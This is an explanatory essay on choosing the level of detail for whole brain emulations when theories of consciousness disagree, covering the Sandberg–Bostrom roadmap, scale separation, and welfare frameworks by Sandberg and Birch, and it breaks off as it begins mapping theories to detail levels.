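# Choosing how detailed a brain emulation should be when theories of consciousness disagree

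## Brain emulations and their levels of detail

Whole brain emulation, popularly called "uploading", is a proposed way of copying a particular brain into software. In the version that researchers discuss most, technicians would preserve a brain, cut it into very thin slices, image the slices under a microscope, and use the images to build a computer model that runs the way the brain did. Nobody has done this with a human brain. Complete wiring diagrams exist for a few small animals, such as the roundworm *C. elegans* and the fruit fly, but Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025), in *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, put comprehensive emulation of mouse and human brains at the proof-of-concept stage.

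Every brain emulation leaves out some detail. The software might track signals between whole brain regions, the firing of every neuron, or the position of every molecule. Finer detail takes more data and computing power, which is a good reason to choose a less detailed emulation. But makers who want the emulation to have experiences, or want to be sure it has none, need to know which details experience depends on. Theories of consciousness give conflicting answers, and some imply that no software is enough to produce experience.

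In this debate, a system is conscious if it can have experiences, meaning that there is something it is like to be that system. It is sentient if it can have experiences that feel good or bad, such as pleasure and pain. A being has moral status if it matters for its own sake, so that others owe it consideration. A conscious system could in principle see colours but never suffer, and philosophers disagree about how much consideration others would owe it.

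### Emulation and simulation

Most discussion of the subject starts from Sandberg and Bostrom's technical report *Whole Brain Emulation* (2008), known as "the roadmap". The report combines an earlier white paper with the results of a two-day workshop that Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute hosted in May 2007 for experts in neuroscience, brain scanning, computing and nanotechnology. Sandberg and Bostrom called it a first draft. Later work still uses its vocabulary, including its distinction between an emulation and a simulation.

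A simulation mimics a system's outward results. An emulation mimics the causal workings inside the system, at some chosen level of description, and produces the right results because the workings are right. Sandberg and Bostrom also give a formal version. Let a brain have an internal state x(t), which changes under inputs I by a rule f and produces outputs O by a rule g:

x(t+1) = f(I, x(t)),  O(t) = g(x(t))

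A model has its own state X and rules F and G. It simulates the brain if, given the same inputs and nearly the same starting state, it produces the same outputs within some tolerance. It emulates the brain if F is also the same as the brain's rule f after a one-to-one relabelling of the states. This extra condition excludes a model whose inner process is wrong but whose output rule G compensates for the error.

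Taken strictly, this standard is too demanding for a brain model. Even three neurons can form a chaotic system, in which a tiny initial difference grows until the model no longer resembles the original. Sandberg and Bostrom therefore suggest a softer standard, that the model's errors should be smaller than the brain's own noise. The model then behaves as the original might have, which is about all one could say of the same brain on another day.

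Zanichelli and colleagues illustrate the distinction with a language model trained on a person's diary. The model may reproduce the writer's style and opinions very well, but a diary contains far too little information to determine the writer's brain. If asked about a childhood memory that isn't in the diary, the model would probably make one up, whereas an emulation would either find the memory trace or report that there is none.

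An emulation has "the same inner workings" as the original only at some level of detail. Software that emulates an old computer reproduces the processor and memory but ignores the voltages in the circuits, because they don't matter to someone running an old program. Emulating an analogue video effect might require reproducing the electronics in detail. Which properties are relevant depends on what the emulation is for, and Sandberg and Bostrom call this "a crucial issue".

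### The eleven levels

John Fiala, one of the workshop's participants, proposed a scale of detail for brains, which Sandberg and Bostrom adapted. From level 4 onwards, each level includes everything in the previous one and adds to it.

| Level | Name in the roadmap | What the software keeps track of | In everyday terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Computational module | Abstract information processing, as in classic AI programs | A job description for the mind, with no brain parts in it |
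| 2 | Brain region connectivity | Each brain area as a functional module, wired to the others on a plan common to the species | Departments and the phone lines between them |
| 3 | Analog network population model | Neurons or groups of neurons, with their activity averaged over time | The loudness of a crowd, without the separate shouts |
| 4 | Spiking neural network | Individual firing and the changing state of synapses, the junctions between neurons | Every shout, and who hears it |
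| 5 | Electrophysiology | Ion channels, ion concentrations, currents and voltages across the cell | Each neuron as a branching cable, cut into short pieces with their own voltages |
| 6 | Metabolome | Concentrations of neurotransmitters and of the chemicals of metabolism | The chemical broth in each piece of cable |
| 7 | Proteome | Concentrations of proteins, and how active the genes are | A stock list of the cell's machine parts |
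| 8 | States of protein complexes | How proteins join into larger units | Which parts are bolted together, and how |
| 9 | Distribution of complexes | Where those units sit, and the cell's inner geometry | The factory's floor plan |
| 10 | Stochastic behaviour of single molecules | The position of each molecule and its random motion | Every molecule, jostling its neighbours |
| 11 | Quantum | Quantum interactions in and between molecules | The physics that holds each molecule together |

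A neuron at level 4 is usually a "point neuron", a single unit with no internal parts. At level 5 it is a "compartment model", divided into many electrically distinct pieces. Much of the practical argument about brain emulation is about whether emulations need the added detail of level 5.

Sandberg and Bostrom call the coarse, low-numbered levels "higher" and the fine, high-numbered ones "lower", while other authors do the reverse. The terms "coarse" and "fine" avoid this confusion.

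Coarse models take little computing power to run, but they are hard to build. To write a level 2 model, someone has to know what each brain region computes, and nobody knows this in nearly enough detail. A level 10 model would mostly require basic mechanics, plus a huge number of simple facts about which molecule is where. As the detail gets finer, the builder needs less understanding but more computing power, and level 11 may need more computing power than it is possible to provide. Sandberg and Bostrom regard the middle of the scale as promising partly because the builder needs to know the parts and the local rules by which they affect one another, but can know fairly little about why the whole brain thinks.

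Some features of the brain don't fit neatly on the scale because it is unclear whether an emulation should include them at all. Sandberg and Bostrom informally rated how likely it was that a working emulation would need to model several such features. They rated glia, the non-neuronal cells that surround neurons and exchange signals with them, "possible"; signalling chemicals that drift through the space between cells "somewhat likely"; undiscovered neurotransmitters and ion channels "very likely"; and quantum computation "very unlikely". Nearly two decades later, Zanichelli and colleagues still list the question of which biological details a faithful emulation needs as central and unresolved.

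### Scale separation

The hope that a brain emulation can leave out molecules rests on scale separation, which means that one can predict a system's behaviour at a larger scale without tracking the smaller one. Scale separation arises when processes differ so much in size, energy or speed, typically by orders of magnitude, that they stop interfering with one another.

Sandberg and Bostrom give the example of a laser, in which vast numbers of atoms interact with an oscillating electromagnetic field. The patterns of light that the laser produces grow and decay according to their own equations, so a physicist can model them accurately without tracking individual atoms. Electric currents and logical operations in a computer are separate in the same way, so an emulator can work with bits and ignore the electrons. In a turbulent fluid, by contrast, the large motions are not separate from the small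 ones, so predicting the large ones requires simulating the small ones too.

Whether the brain is more like the laser or the turbulent fluid is an open empirical question. Experimenters have influenced an animal's sensory decisions by stimulating individual neurons, so small disturbances can grow into differences in behaviour. This result counts against models at levels 1 to 3, but not against level 4, which includes individual neurons. Sandberg and Bostrom name several possible cut-offs. A simplified model of a synapse's effects might replace its detailed chemistry, concentrations might replace individual molecules, or, less plausibly, models of small columns of cortex might replace models of the neurons in them. If none of these worked, a builder could model the brain as a huge collection of atoms, which would take an enormous amount of computation.

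Emulation fails if no cut-off exists. In the equations above, a model at a given level needs a rule f that takes the brain's state at that level and returns its next state at that level. Without scale separation there is no such rule, because the next state also depends on finer details that the model leaves out. One could still build useful simulations of particular circuits, but none would reproduce the causal structure of the whole brain. Modelling everything down to the quantum level would avoid the problem in principle, but the computation may be infeasible, and quantum physics limits what a scan could read.

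Some recent critics think this is true of the brain. Borjan Milinkovic, who developed the view with Jaan Aru, summarises it in Research in Estonia's *A new theory of biological computation might explain consciousness* (2026). He argues that computation in the brain is "scale-inseparable", meaning that causes run through ion channels, dendrites (a neuron's receiving branches), circuits and whole-brain activity at once, and that the algorithm can't be cleanly separated from the physical material that carries it out. *Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence?* (2025) collects related claims by Anil Seth and Rosa Cao.

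If critics are right that the brain's levels are entangled, it matters a great deal, but interaction between levels does not by itself rule out emulation. Compartment models are built to let ion channels, dendrites and circuits affect one another. To rule out emulation, a critic would have to show that the entanglement continues through every lower level, so that no intermediate level is self-contained. In the summary, Milinkovic asserts this more than demonstrates it.

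The link between scale inseparability and consciousness needs its own argument. According to *Artificial Intelligence as an Opportunity for the Science of Consciousness* (2025), Milinkovic and Aru have not fully established why scale inseparability should be part of what consciousness is, rather than an accident of how biology produces it. *What biology can, and cannot, tell us about conscious AI* (2026) compares brains with calculators, which can add two whole numbers without any of the extensive biology a brain relies on to do so.

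Scale separation can be tested, at least for brain function. Sandberg and Bostrom propose emulating small, well-understood pieces of nervous system at several levels of detail and comparing each model with the real tissue. If a model at some level does what the tissue does, scale separation holds for that piece at that level or a coarser one.

### What would count as success

The roadmap's second scale, which is easy to confuse with the eleven levels, measures how much an emulation achieves, whatever its level of detail. The first three criteria on this scale don't yet require an emulation. Criterion 1a is a parts list, which lists the brain's components at some size, with their properties and interactions. Criterion 1b is a complete three-dimensional scan, and criterion 2 is a database that combines the scan with the parts list.

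At criterion 3, a "functional brain emulation", the model runs and shows basic brain-like activity, such as deep sleep or wakefulness. At criterion 4, it has the full range of behaviour and learning typical of its species. At criterion 5, its activity resembles that of the original brain more than that of any other, and it keeps most of that brain's memories and skills, so the owner of an emulated pet should recognise the animal.

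Criterion 6 has three parts. An emulation meets 6a if it can fill a social role, for instance by doing all the tasks of a human job. In the extreme case, people who know the original could not tell which of the two was answering them. An emulation meets 6b, "mind emulation", if it has the same kind of subjective experience as the original brain would have had. It meets 6c if it is a continuation of the original person, someone whose future the original would have reason to care about as their own.

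The roadmap gives consciousness its own criterion, but Sandberg and Bostrom chose not to examine it. Citing the "conceptual issues of consciousness", they set aside criteria 6a, 6b and 6c and concentrate on 1 to 5. They add that it isn't obvious how far meeting criteria 4 and 5 would also satisfy the rest. The roadmap therefore leaves open the possibility that an emulation could fully meet criterion 5 without being conscious.

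The assumptions divide at the same point. The practical ones are that a computer can compute whatever matters in brain activity, that scale separation holds somewhere between the atom and the whole brain, that builders can understand the components without understanding the entire brain, that a machine able to run the emulation can be built, and that the model needs to include only the brain and some parts of the body. Sandberg and Bostrom see no need for strong metaphysical assumptions up to and including 6a. Criterion 6b requires one, multiple realizability, the thesis that different physical things can have the same mental state. They think enough apparent success with emulation would be persuasive evidence for it. That inference seems hasty, because someone who denies that software can be conscious can consistently predict that a good emulation will behave exactly like a person.

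### The workshop poll

The roadmap's best-known finding about levels comes from an informal poll of workshop participants. Asked how detailed an emulation would have to be, they gave a range of answers, with an apparent consensus on levels 4 to 6. Two were more optimistic about coarser models. Two others suspected that elements of levels 8 and 9 might be necessary at first, although most of a mature emulation could run at level 4 or 5 once people understood the basics. Fiala thought emulation probably needs at least level 4 to capture what is specific to an individual brain, and probably level 6 or finer to capture the full contribution of ion channels, chemical signalling inside cells, protein changes and synaptic randomness to the brain's computing. Others put the minimum for individuality at level 5.

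The group was small. The acknowledgements name thirteen participants, all of whom had accepted an invitation to discuss how brain emulation might work. More importantly, the workshop deliberately avoided theory of mind, personal identity and ethics, so participants were judging which level would reproduce the workings of a brain. The poll alone therefore can't support the claim that *consciousness* needs the detail of levels 4 to 6. Experience might depend only on some coarse pattern of organisation, in which case level 4 is more than enough. Or it might depend on a physical feature that makes no difference to behaviour, in which case even a functionally perfect level 6 emulation would miss it.

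A larger and more recent survey also leaves the question open. *What are memories made of?* (Zeleznikow-Johnston, Kendziorra and McKenzie, 2025) asked 312 neuroscientists where the brain stores long-term memories. About 70% agreed that they are stored mainly in the connections between neurons and the strengths of synapses, rather than in molecular detail. Yet a majority also thought that reading a memory out of a preserved brain would require the types and locations of individual biomolecules in at least some cases, which sounds much closer to level 9 or 10 than to level 4. The two answers are compatible because a scan may need to record more detail than the model simulates. One might need to measure molecules to work out how strong a synapse is, and then simulate nothing finer than the synapse.

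The median respondent gave a 40% probability that a preserved brain's structure, together with general data about the species, could in theory yield an emulation with the original's long-term memory behaviour. Adding recordings from the same animal's living brain raised the median to 62%. On the easier task of decoding at least some memories from a preserved brain, answers clustered around 10% and 75%, so relatively few people held a view close to the median of about 40%. Response rates were low (12% among memory specialists and 7% among the others), and the questions concerned memory and behaviour.

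### The critical level

A builder who cares about criterion 6b wants to know the critical level, which is the coarsest description of a system that still keeps everything consciousness depends on. This definition follows *From cacophony to hierarchy* (Chandaria, Muñoz Morán and colleagues, 2026), which bases it on coarse-graining. Coarse-graining means grouping together all the detailed states that look alike at a lower resolution, as physicists do when they describe trillions of gas molecules by one temperature and one pressure. A description coarser than the critical level groups together systems that differ in consciousness, while a finer one includes distinctions that make no difference to it.

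The philosopher John Searle, a critic of the idea that programs can have minds, pointed out that a simulated hurricane gets nobody wet. Chandaria and colleagues reply that a simulated calculator really adds. Software keeps the abstract pattern and discards the material, which preserves addition, because addition consists in the pattern, but not wetness. Searle's example therefore doesn't show whether consciousness is more like addition or wetness, and the analogy is useful only once the critical level is known.

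Chandaria and colleagues admit that a single critical level is an idealisation. A theory may place conditions at several levels or on the relations between them, so they use the finest level that any part of the theory requires. Their five levels run from outward behaviour to the organism in its environment and don't correspond one to one with the roadmap's eleven.

If the critical level is somewhere on the roadmap's scale and software can reproduce what matters there, choosing too coarse a level is riskier than choosing too fine a one. By definition, an accurate emulation at a finer level than the critical one contains everything consciousness needs, plus some unnecessary detail, whereas a coarser emulation may leave out something consciousness needs. On a substrate view, which holds that consciousness also needs a particular physical or living basis, extra detail in software on an ordinary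 computer doesn't help at any level.

Nobody knows the critical level of detail, and the builder can't wait until somebody does. The trial and error that Sandberg and Bostrom recommend for brain function works because an experimenter can compare the model's output with the tissue's. Consciousness has no output to compare in this way, and Chandaria and colleagues note that there is no consensus on the principles or measurements for attributing it even to living creatures.

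Scanning a brain requires a decision about how much detail to record. The workshop's consensus was that emulation at levels 4 to 6 needs images with a resolution of 5 × 5 × 50 nanometres, fine enough to trace the thinnest nerve fibres. Electron microscopes can reach that resolution, but Zanichelli and colleagues explain that they reveal very little about which receptors and ion channels are present, and that the slicing destroys the brain. Any detail the scan missed is therefore lost. People who work on preserving brains for possible revival already face a version of this problem. According to *Practitioner forecasts of technological progress in biostasis* (2025), most of them favour keeping as much molecular structure as possible because they can't yet tell which details will prove essential.

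Preserving a brain only postpones the choice of detail, since someone eventually has to decide what to scan and what to run. Sandberg and Bostrom expect early emulations to need finer detail than later ones, because the first builders won't yet have the experience to know which elements they can safely leave out.

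## Assuming consciousness when in doubt

Nobody can yet establish whether a brain emulation would be conscious. Assuming consciousness when in doubt is a reasonable rule for deciding how to treat an emulation, but a poor one for deciding how detailed to make it, because builders want different things and the level of detail that is cautious for one is reckless for another.

A person can consistently refuse both to hurt an emulation and to become one. Suppose a well-informed person thinks there is a 30% chance that a certain kind of human emulation is conscious. A 30% chance of torturing someone is an excellent reason not to run painful experiments on it. But 30% is far too low to justify having their own brain sliced up in the hope of waking as the copy.

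### Treating an emulation like its original

The best-known rule for treating emulations comes from Anders Sandberg, who co-wrote the roadmap. In *Ethics of brain emulations*, Sandberg (2014) regards the moral status of animal emulations as uncertain and proposes a "principle of analogy" for judging how people treat them. BioEdge's *Great suffering software!* quotes the central instruction, which is to suppose that an emulation "could have the same mental properties" as its original and to treat it accordingly. This amounts to a principle of assuming the most, since people must act as though an emulated rat might feel whatever a rat feels, even if they don't believe it feels pain.

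Sandberg explained his reasons in an interview for Ars Technica's *If software looks like a brain and acts like a brain*. If he pinches a lab rat's tail, the rat squeals and runs off, and this is a serious matter under the rules on animal research. He asks whether it would be as bad to put on virtual reality gloves and pinch the tail of a simulated rat. Sandberg thinks it is too quick to answer, as many people would, that it's only software. Humans have no experience of being anything other than flesh and blood, and we may never have met suffering software only because we haven't had the chance. Software might even be capable of something worse than suffering. IEET's *How much should we care for virtual mice?* (2015), a summary of one of his talks, concludes that an experiment too painful for a real animal may be too painful for its emulation.

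Ars Technica quotes Sandberg as saying that emulations should get the same treatment as the corresponding animal "absent countervailing evidence". Asked what such evidence would look like, he gave the simple case of an emulation whose internal electrical activity looked nothing like the real animal's, which would suggest that the copy isn't close at all. If an emulation had the equivalent of an epileptic seizure, that would also suggest it probably isn't conscious, though he found that case closer to something worrying.

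This evidence is weaker than it looks, because strange activity shows that the emulation is a bad copy of a rat, and a bad copy could still feel something. It is also unclear how the clause applies to coarse models. A level 3 model can't reproduce the firing of individual cells even when it works perfectly. If that difference alone counted as countervailing evidence, builders could avoid the rule by choosing a coarser level.

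Part of the rule's appeal is that treating software kindly could take little effort. Sandberg suggests virtual painkillers, which would leave out the signals that correspond to pain, and he expects them to be far better than real ones. According to Ars Technica, the reasoning is that anyone who knows enough to create a digital brain capable of suffering should know enough to bypass its pain centres. But the roadmap's mid-scale emulations don't require their builder to understand the whole brain, so the builder might create pain without knowing which signals to remove. The article also points out that animals can suffer in ways other than pain, and Sandberg's own list of ethical problems includes an extremely monotonous virtual environment.

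Analogies with animals give less guidance when an emulation can do things that no animal can. In Live Science's *Uploading the Mind*, Sandberg says that death is usually bad because it may involve suffering and irreversibly ends experience and identity. An emulation destroyed and restored from a backup loses only what happened since the backup, which seems less bad. Killing an emulated mouse at the end of an experiment might therefore matter less than killing a real one, if somebody keeps the file and might run it again.

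A faster emulation could suffer for longer in the same laboratory time. Ars Technica reports that emulations could run a million times faster than biological brains. At that speed, one minute in the laboratory would be almost two years for the emulation, so any limit on how long an experiment may hurt an animal would have to be measured in the emulation's time. For human emulations, Gizmodo's *Would it be evil to build a functional brain* raises the opposite worry, that an emulation might need a right to run in real time to take part in ordinary society.

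An emulation would also be vulnerable to anyone with access to its computer, who could erase, alter or copy it. Chomanski (2022), in *Sims and Vulnerability*, compares a human emulation to a very small child who depends on others for survival, except that the emulation may have an adult's mind and the dependence may never end. In his thought experiment, a genie offers to turn a frozen embryo into a child and give a man named Balthasar sole control of an implant that can kill the child or change its personality. Accepting is permissible if everyone in Balthasar's world reliably does what justice requires, but clearly impermissible if everyone there enjoys cruelty.

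Chomanski concludes that whether it is permissible to create such vulnerable beings depends on what restrains the people around them from mistreating them. So the decision to build an emulation depends partly on how one expects others to treat it, and an unenforced rule to treat it kindly is a poor reason to go ahead.

### Birch's sentience candidates

The philosopher Jonathan Birch takes a more graded approach in *The Edge of Sentience* (2024). He calls a system a "sentience candidate" if the evidence implies a realistic possibility of sentience that it would be irresponsible to ignore in decisions that affect the system, and if that evidence is rich enough to identify risks to its welfare and design precautions. A system that falls short is an "investigation priority" if further research could plausibly make it a candidate and human activity affects it in ways that might then call for precautions.

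His reason for caution comes from human medicine. Kate Bainbridge, aged 26, was unresponsive for about five months after inflammation of the brain and spinal cord. Her carers presumed she was unconscious and never explained her feeding tube to her. Once she could communicate again, she said the treatment had been frightening and painful, and that she had tried to hold her breath to escape it.

Once something is called a candidate, people have a duty to work out which precautions are proportionate to the risk. Birch wants panels of ordinary citizens, informed by experts, to do this. They would ask whether a proposed precaution is permissible in principle, whether it reduces the risk enough, whether a less harmful measure would also be enough, and whether the precaution is consistent with their other commitments.

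Birch applies this to brain emulation through OpenWorm, a project begun in 2011 to emulate all 302 neurons of the roundworm *C. elegans*. In 2014 the project put an early version into a Lego robot. Nobody had programmed the robot to behave like a worm, but it stopped when something stimulated its "nose" and moved forwards or backwards when its touch sensors fired. No full emulation exists yet. The worm's wiring diagram doesn't show how strong the connections are or how experience changes them, and when a worm steers towards a smell, some of the processing happens inside a single neuron.

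Birch says that if OpenWorm had succeeded, the emulated worm would not have been a sentience candidate, because on current evidence the real worm is only an investigation priority. But researchers would have moved on to bigger brains, such as those of adult insects, zebrafish and mice, which are all candidates. He thinks a complete neuron-by-neuron emulation of one of these animals, moving through a virtual environment or driving a robot body, must also count as a candidate if it produces the behaviour that made the original animal a candidate. He accepts that sentience could conceivably depend on processes at a smaller scale than behaviour does, but he doesn't think anyone should risk assuming that it does.

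The legal protections for the animals being emulated are useful for comparing the two approaches. *The Interests of Digital Minds* describes the British system, in which every experiment on living vertebrates or cephalopods (octopuses and their relatives) needs a project licence with a cost-benefit assessment, a personal licence for each researcher and a licensed establishment with its own welfare body. The system does not cover worms or flies.

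| Emulated animal | Sandberg's principle of analogy | Birch's framework |
|---|---|---|
| Roundworm | Whatever care a real worm gets, which in a British laboratory means no licence | Not a candidate; a case for more research into whether worms are sentient |
| Adult fly | Whatever care a real fly gets, which again means no licence | A candidate if it behaves like a fly, so its makers must consider proportionate precautions |
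| Mouse | The care a laboratory mouse gets, including licences, a weighing of harm against benefit, and pain relief | A candidate if it behaves like a mouse, with regulation similar to that for live animals |

The two approaches give similar results for the mouse and different ones for the fly. Ars Technica expects emulated worms and insects to cause little concern, since even strict laboratory standards place few restrictions on what researchers do to invertebrates. This is a weakness in the principle of analogy if "treat it correspondingly" means treating the emulation however the original is actually treated. Birch makes the same objection to the philosopher Susan Schneider's proposal to give possibly conscious AI the same legal protections as other sentient beings. In a country where laboratory rats have no protection, an emulated rat would have none either. The obvious fix is to treat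 the emulation as people *ought* to treat the original, but that requires first working out how people ought to treat a fly.

The principle of analogy works better for emulations that can't behave. A complete mouse brain running with no body, real or virtual, can't squeal or run away, so it doesn't meet the behavioural condition in Birch's example. Under Sandberg's principle, it would still get the same protection as a mouse. Birch's general definition of a candidate is broader than his example, so he could include this case, but he would need another kind of evidence.

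As a fallback, Birch proposes licences for companies whose work creates even a small risk of producing a sentience candidate, intentionally or not. A company running emulations of disembodied mouse brains would find it hard to claim that it posed no such risk. Licensed companies would have to follow a code of practice, which he tentatively suggests should require them to justify their work in writing to an independent panel, immediately publish any behaviour that would count as a sign of sentience in an animal, and be open about how many candidates they are making and of what type.

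### Caution in choosing a level

A builder who wants an emulation to have experiences can add extra detail as a precaution, with little downside as far as consciousness is concerned. This builder fears missing experience, in which the emulation isn't conscious but its makers think it is. Extra detail is a danger for a builder who wants the emulation to have no experiences, because it could lead to unnoticed experience, in which the emulation is conscious but its makers think it isn't.

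| Purpose of the emulation | Harm from unnoticed experience | Harm from missing experience | Safer direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test animal for painful experiments | Severe, and multiplied by every copy | Small: wasted painkillers and paperwork | Coarser |
| Model for studying how a brain works | Severe if the study involves damage or distress | Small, unless the study is about consciousness | Coarser, as far as the science allows |
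| Worker for a dangerous job, such as space exploration | Severe: forced labour by someone who can suffer | Moderate: rights and sympathy go to something that can't benefit | Coarser, if it can still do the job |
| Survival of a particular person | Severe: others may neglect or delete a real person | Total: the person has died and the copy's behaviour hides it | Finer |

The test animal is a harder case than it looks in the table. A model of a mouse is useful because it responds as a mouse would, but each increase in realism makes it more plausible that the model feels something. Discover Magazine's *Artificial Brains May Pose a Startling Ethical Dilemma* (2023) describes the same problem with brain organoids, small lumps of brain tissue that scientists grow in the laboratory. Scientists can't learn much from organoids unless they resemble real brains, but the closer organoids come to consciousness,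 the harder it is to justify using them.

An experiment rarely needs the whole animal, so emulators can often run only part of it. A test of an eye drug, for example, might need only a retina. But it isn't always obvious which parts are safe to run alone. Even a brainstem with no cortex attached may not be harmless, because Birch would count an organoid as a sentience candidate if it had a functioning brainstem that regulated arousal and produced sleep-wake cycles, and he says an artificial equivalent of the brainstem would also suffice.

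A coarse emulation might still feel something. If experience depends only on how a few large brain systems share information, a level 2 or 3 model could have it. Under the principle of analogy, a laboratory that deliberately built a coarse mouse emulation would still have to treat it like a mouse until it had evidence to the contrary. The laboratory's good intentions wouldn't count as evidence. It would need an argument, drawn from a theory of consciousness, that consciousness depends on something the model leaves out.

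A person who hopes to survive as an emulation faces the reverse problem, since a coarse copy might say everything that person would say and experience nothing. Chomanski reports the philosopher Eric Mandelbaum's suggestion that consciousness might arise from the way neurons convert information between electrical and chemical forms. Chomanski takes this to mean that an emulation would have to model processes below the level of the neuron. If so, a level 4 copy would be a poor choice for this person, and a more detailed one would be somewhat better. But Mandelbaum also raises the possibility that our particular neural hardware is essential, in which case more detailed software would not help. Even if the copy were conscious, the added detail would not show that it was the same person.

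These purposes conflict in practice. The first successful emulations will probably be of animals, whose brains are smaller and easier to obtain. Anyone developing human emulation for the sake of survival would want to test the method on mice at the same fine level of detail they planned to use for people. Those emulated mice would be the most likely to suffer, but making them less detailed would spoil the test. The sensible response is to keep the fine detail and treat the emulated mice as the principle of analogy requires.

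### Conscious but damaged

An emulation could also be conscious and in a terrible state because the builder left out something that a healthy mind needs. Neither of the errors above covers this case, since both involve an emulation that either has its original's experiences or has none.

Philosophers have raised this kind of worry about artificial consciousness in general. Chomanski summarises arguments by Thomas Metzinger, John Basl and Sander Beckers that researchers might accidentally create suffering on an enormous scale, because they could make engineering errors and be unable to tell when a system has become conscious or what its consciousness is like. The researchers would then not know that there was any suffering to stop. Metzinger wants to ban such research outright, while Basl favours milder measures.

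One likely engineering error in a brain emulation is leaving out detail that turns out to matter. For example, real brains release their own painkilling chemicals. If a builder copied the circuits that carry pain but left out the chemistry that dampens it, the emulation could feel more pain than the original ever did, and for longer. This is the opposite of a virtual painkiller, though the same sort of omission could produce either.

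Krzanowski and Krzanowski (2023), in *Does whole brain emulation entail the emulation of mental disorders?*, argue that mental illness would be a risk even in a perfect copy. They reason that all mental functions are functions of the brain, that the human brain has a propensity for mental disorder, and that a whole brain emulation by definition reproduces all the brain's functions. The emulation would therefore have the same propensity. They cite that 21% of American adults experienced mental illness in 2020 to show how common the propensity is.

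The conclusion follows, but mostly because the third premise defines emulation so strictly. It covers only copies good enough to count as a particular individual's brain, and the Krzanowskis explicitly set aside partial ones. They mention that flaws introduced during construction would be a second source of disorder, but don't discuss it further. That second source matters more for choosing a level of detail, because a faithful copy of a healthy person starts with the original's risk of illness, while an unfaithful copy adds a risk that nobody has measured. A bad environment could add still more risk, however good the copy.

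This changes the advice for someone who wants a test animal that can't suffer. Suppose, again for illustration, that consciousness needs level 3 and healthy functioning needs level 5. An emulated mouse would feel nothing at level 2, be conscious but damaged at levels 3 and 4, and be conscious and healthy at level 5. A builder who moved from level 5 to level 4 out of kindness would make things worse, so slightly reducing the detail is a dubious precaution. The builder should either go far below any level at which experience is plausible or build a healthy animal and look after it. If consciousness turns out to need as much detail as healthy functioning does, no level would be detailed enough for consciousness but too coarse for health. The problem would then be smaller, though mistakes in the scan could still do damage at any level.

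The treatment rules are also most likely to miss damaged emulations. Sandberg looks for electrical activity like the real animal's, and Birch's example relies on the animal's normal behaviour. An emulation in permanent distress might show neither. Sandberg's remark about seizures suggests that he saw this problem. A laboratory could partly address it by pausing any run that departs badly from the animal's normal activity, since pausing is easy and stops whatever the emulation may be experiencing.

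### The costs of assuming too much

The main objection to assuming that an emulation is conscious is the burden this can impose. For an emulated mouse, the burden is often very small. Researchers can give it a virtual painkiller by making a few changes to the software, and unless the experiment is about pain, this may not affect the results. The burden could be much larger for human emulations.

BioEdge quotes Sandberg as reasoning that if we may not pull the plug on a biological human in some condition, we may not do it to an emulation in the same condition. Early, imperfect attempts could therefore leave a large number of emulation "patients" that take up significant resources, do nothing to improve the technology and have no realistic chance of a cure. If none of them were conscious, caring for them would waste those resources.

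One option is to pause the patients and store them. A paused emulation uses almost no resources and doesn't suffer, and a better-informed generation could decide whether to repair it. Pausing it is much better than running it in misery, and seems better than deleting it. But storing a conscious person indefinitely isn't obviously fair, and BioEdge raises the question of whether emulations could demand a right to be run occasionally.

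Assuming consciousness would also hinder research. One purpose of emulating animals is to avoid the ethical problems of experimenting on real ones, and giving an emulated mouse a real mouse's protections seems to bring all of those problems back. British researchers have to follow the "Three Rs", which *The Interests of Digital Minds* lists as replacing animals where possible, reducing their number, and refining methods to make them less harmful. Under the principle of analogy, swapping a mouse for its emulation wouldn't clearly count as replacement.

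Using an emulation instead of a living animal could still count as refinement. The experimenter can block pain more completely, restore the emulated animal from a backup and control the procedure far more precisely. Birch also expects scientists to learn a great deal from emulations, because they can manipulate them at a finer grain than living brains. He leans towards licensing over a ban largely to keep those benefits, provided that research on emulations does not become "an ethical free-for-all". On this view, caution means following rules like those that mouse researchers already follow, which would be a nuisance but would not end the field.

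Assuming consciousness when in doubt can also divert attention from other problems. Birch worries that campaigns for AI systems that aren't sentient could distract people from the welfare of animals that are. In *Ethics of brain emulation*, a LessWrong discussion of a draft of Sandberg's paper, one commenter thought that even worrying about animal research showed bad priorities when people raise billions of animals for food in unsavoury conditions. This is a fair point about how campaigners should spend their time, but it is a poor excuse for a laboratory about to run a million copies of a mouse not to switch off the pain if it can.

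Granting rights as a precaution is harder than giving painkillers as a precaution. Birch expects some people to campaign for full human rights for AI systems, and others to devote themselves to artificial companions at the expense of relationships with real sentient beings. He thinks those lives become increasingly absurd if the companions feel nothing. Even a correct judgement that a system is conscious wouldn't settle which rights it should have. Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong write in their review of his book that we don't know the ethical implications of consciousness, though many philosophers hold that some kind of consciousness is sufficient for moral rights.

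Protections can also conflict with safety. Saad argues that if people create AI systems that merit moral consideration, it will be extremely hard to avoid mistreating them while also guarding against systems whose goals clash with ours. Monitoring, editing and shutting down an emulation help keep it under control, but one shouldn't do these things lightly to a person. If the owners limit these measures to protect an emulation that isn't conscious, they give up some control without benefiting anyone.

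These drawbacks count much more against assuming consciousness for every purpose at once than against assuming it for a particular decision, once we have weighed the precaution's burdens against the harm it would prevent. Birch means roughly this by proportionality, which would allow a laboratory to give an emulation pain relief long before anyone gives it the right to vote.

The greatest danger of this assumption is that people will mistake it for a finding. If hospitals, courts and families all treat emulations as conscious people, customers may conclude that uploading works and give up their biological brains, even though nobody has discovered anything about consciousness. Birch addresses a similar problem in medicine. He wants doctors to assume that an unresponsive patient may be able to feel, and to make every clinical decision with that in mind, but not to let the assumption affect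 their estimate of the patient's chances of recovery. A clinic that offered uploading would need to make the same distinction. It could treat every existing emulation as someone who might suffer while telling prospective customers that it doesn't know whether any emulation feels anything.

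## What level of detail each theory of consciousness asks for

A theory of consciousness gives a condition that a system must meet to have experiences. A laboratory that wants a mouse model too coarse to feel anything has to know which conditions the model fails, and a person who hopes to survive as an emulation has to know which ones the emulation would meet. Theorists state these conditions in terms of broadcasts, feedback loops, fields or metabolism, so each condition has to be translated into the roadmap's levels of detail.

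### Critical level and simulation level

According to global workspace theory, information is conscious when the brain broadcasts it to all of its specialised unconscious processes, such as those for vision, memory and language. The psychologist Bernard Baars, who proposed the theory, compared the mind to a theatre. The processes work in the dark and compete to put information on a small lit stage, where it becomes available to all of them.

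Describing a broadcast takes little detail, because one only needs to know which brain systems received what. The critical level is therefore about level 2 or 3. If someone knew exactly what each brain region computes, they could meet the theory's condition with a level 2 program that contains a workspace.

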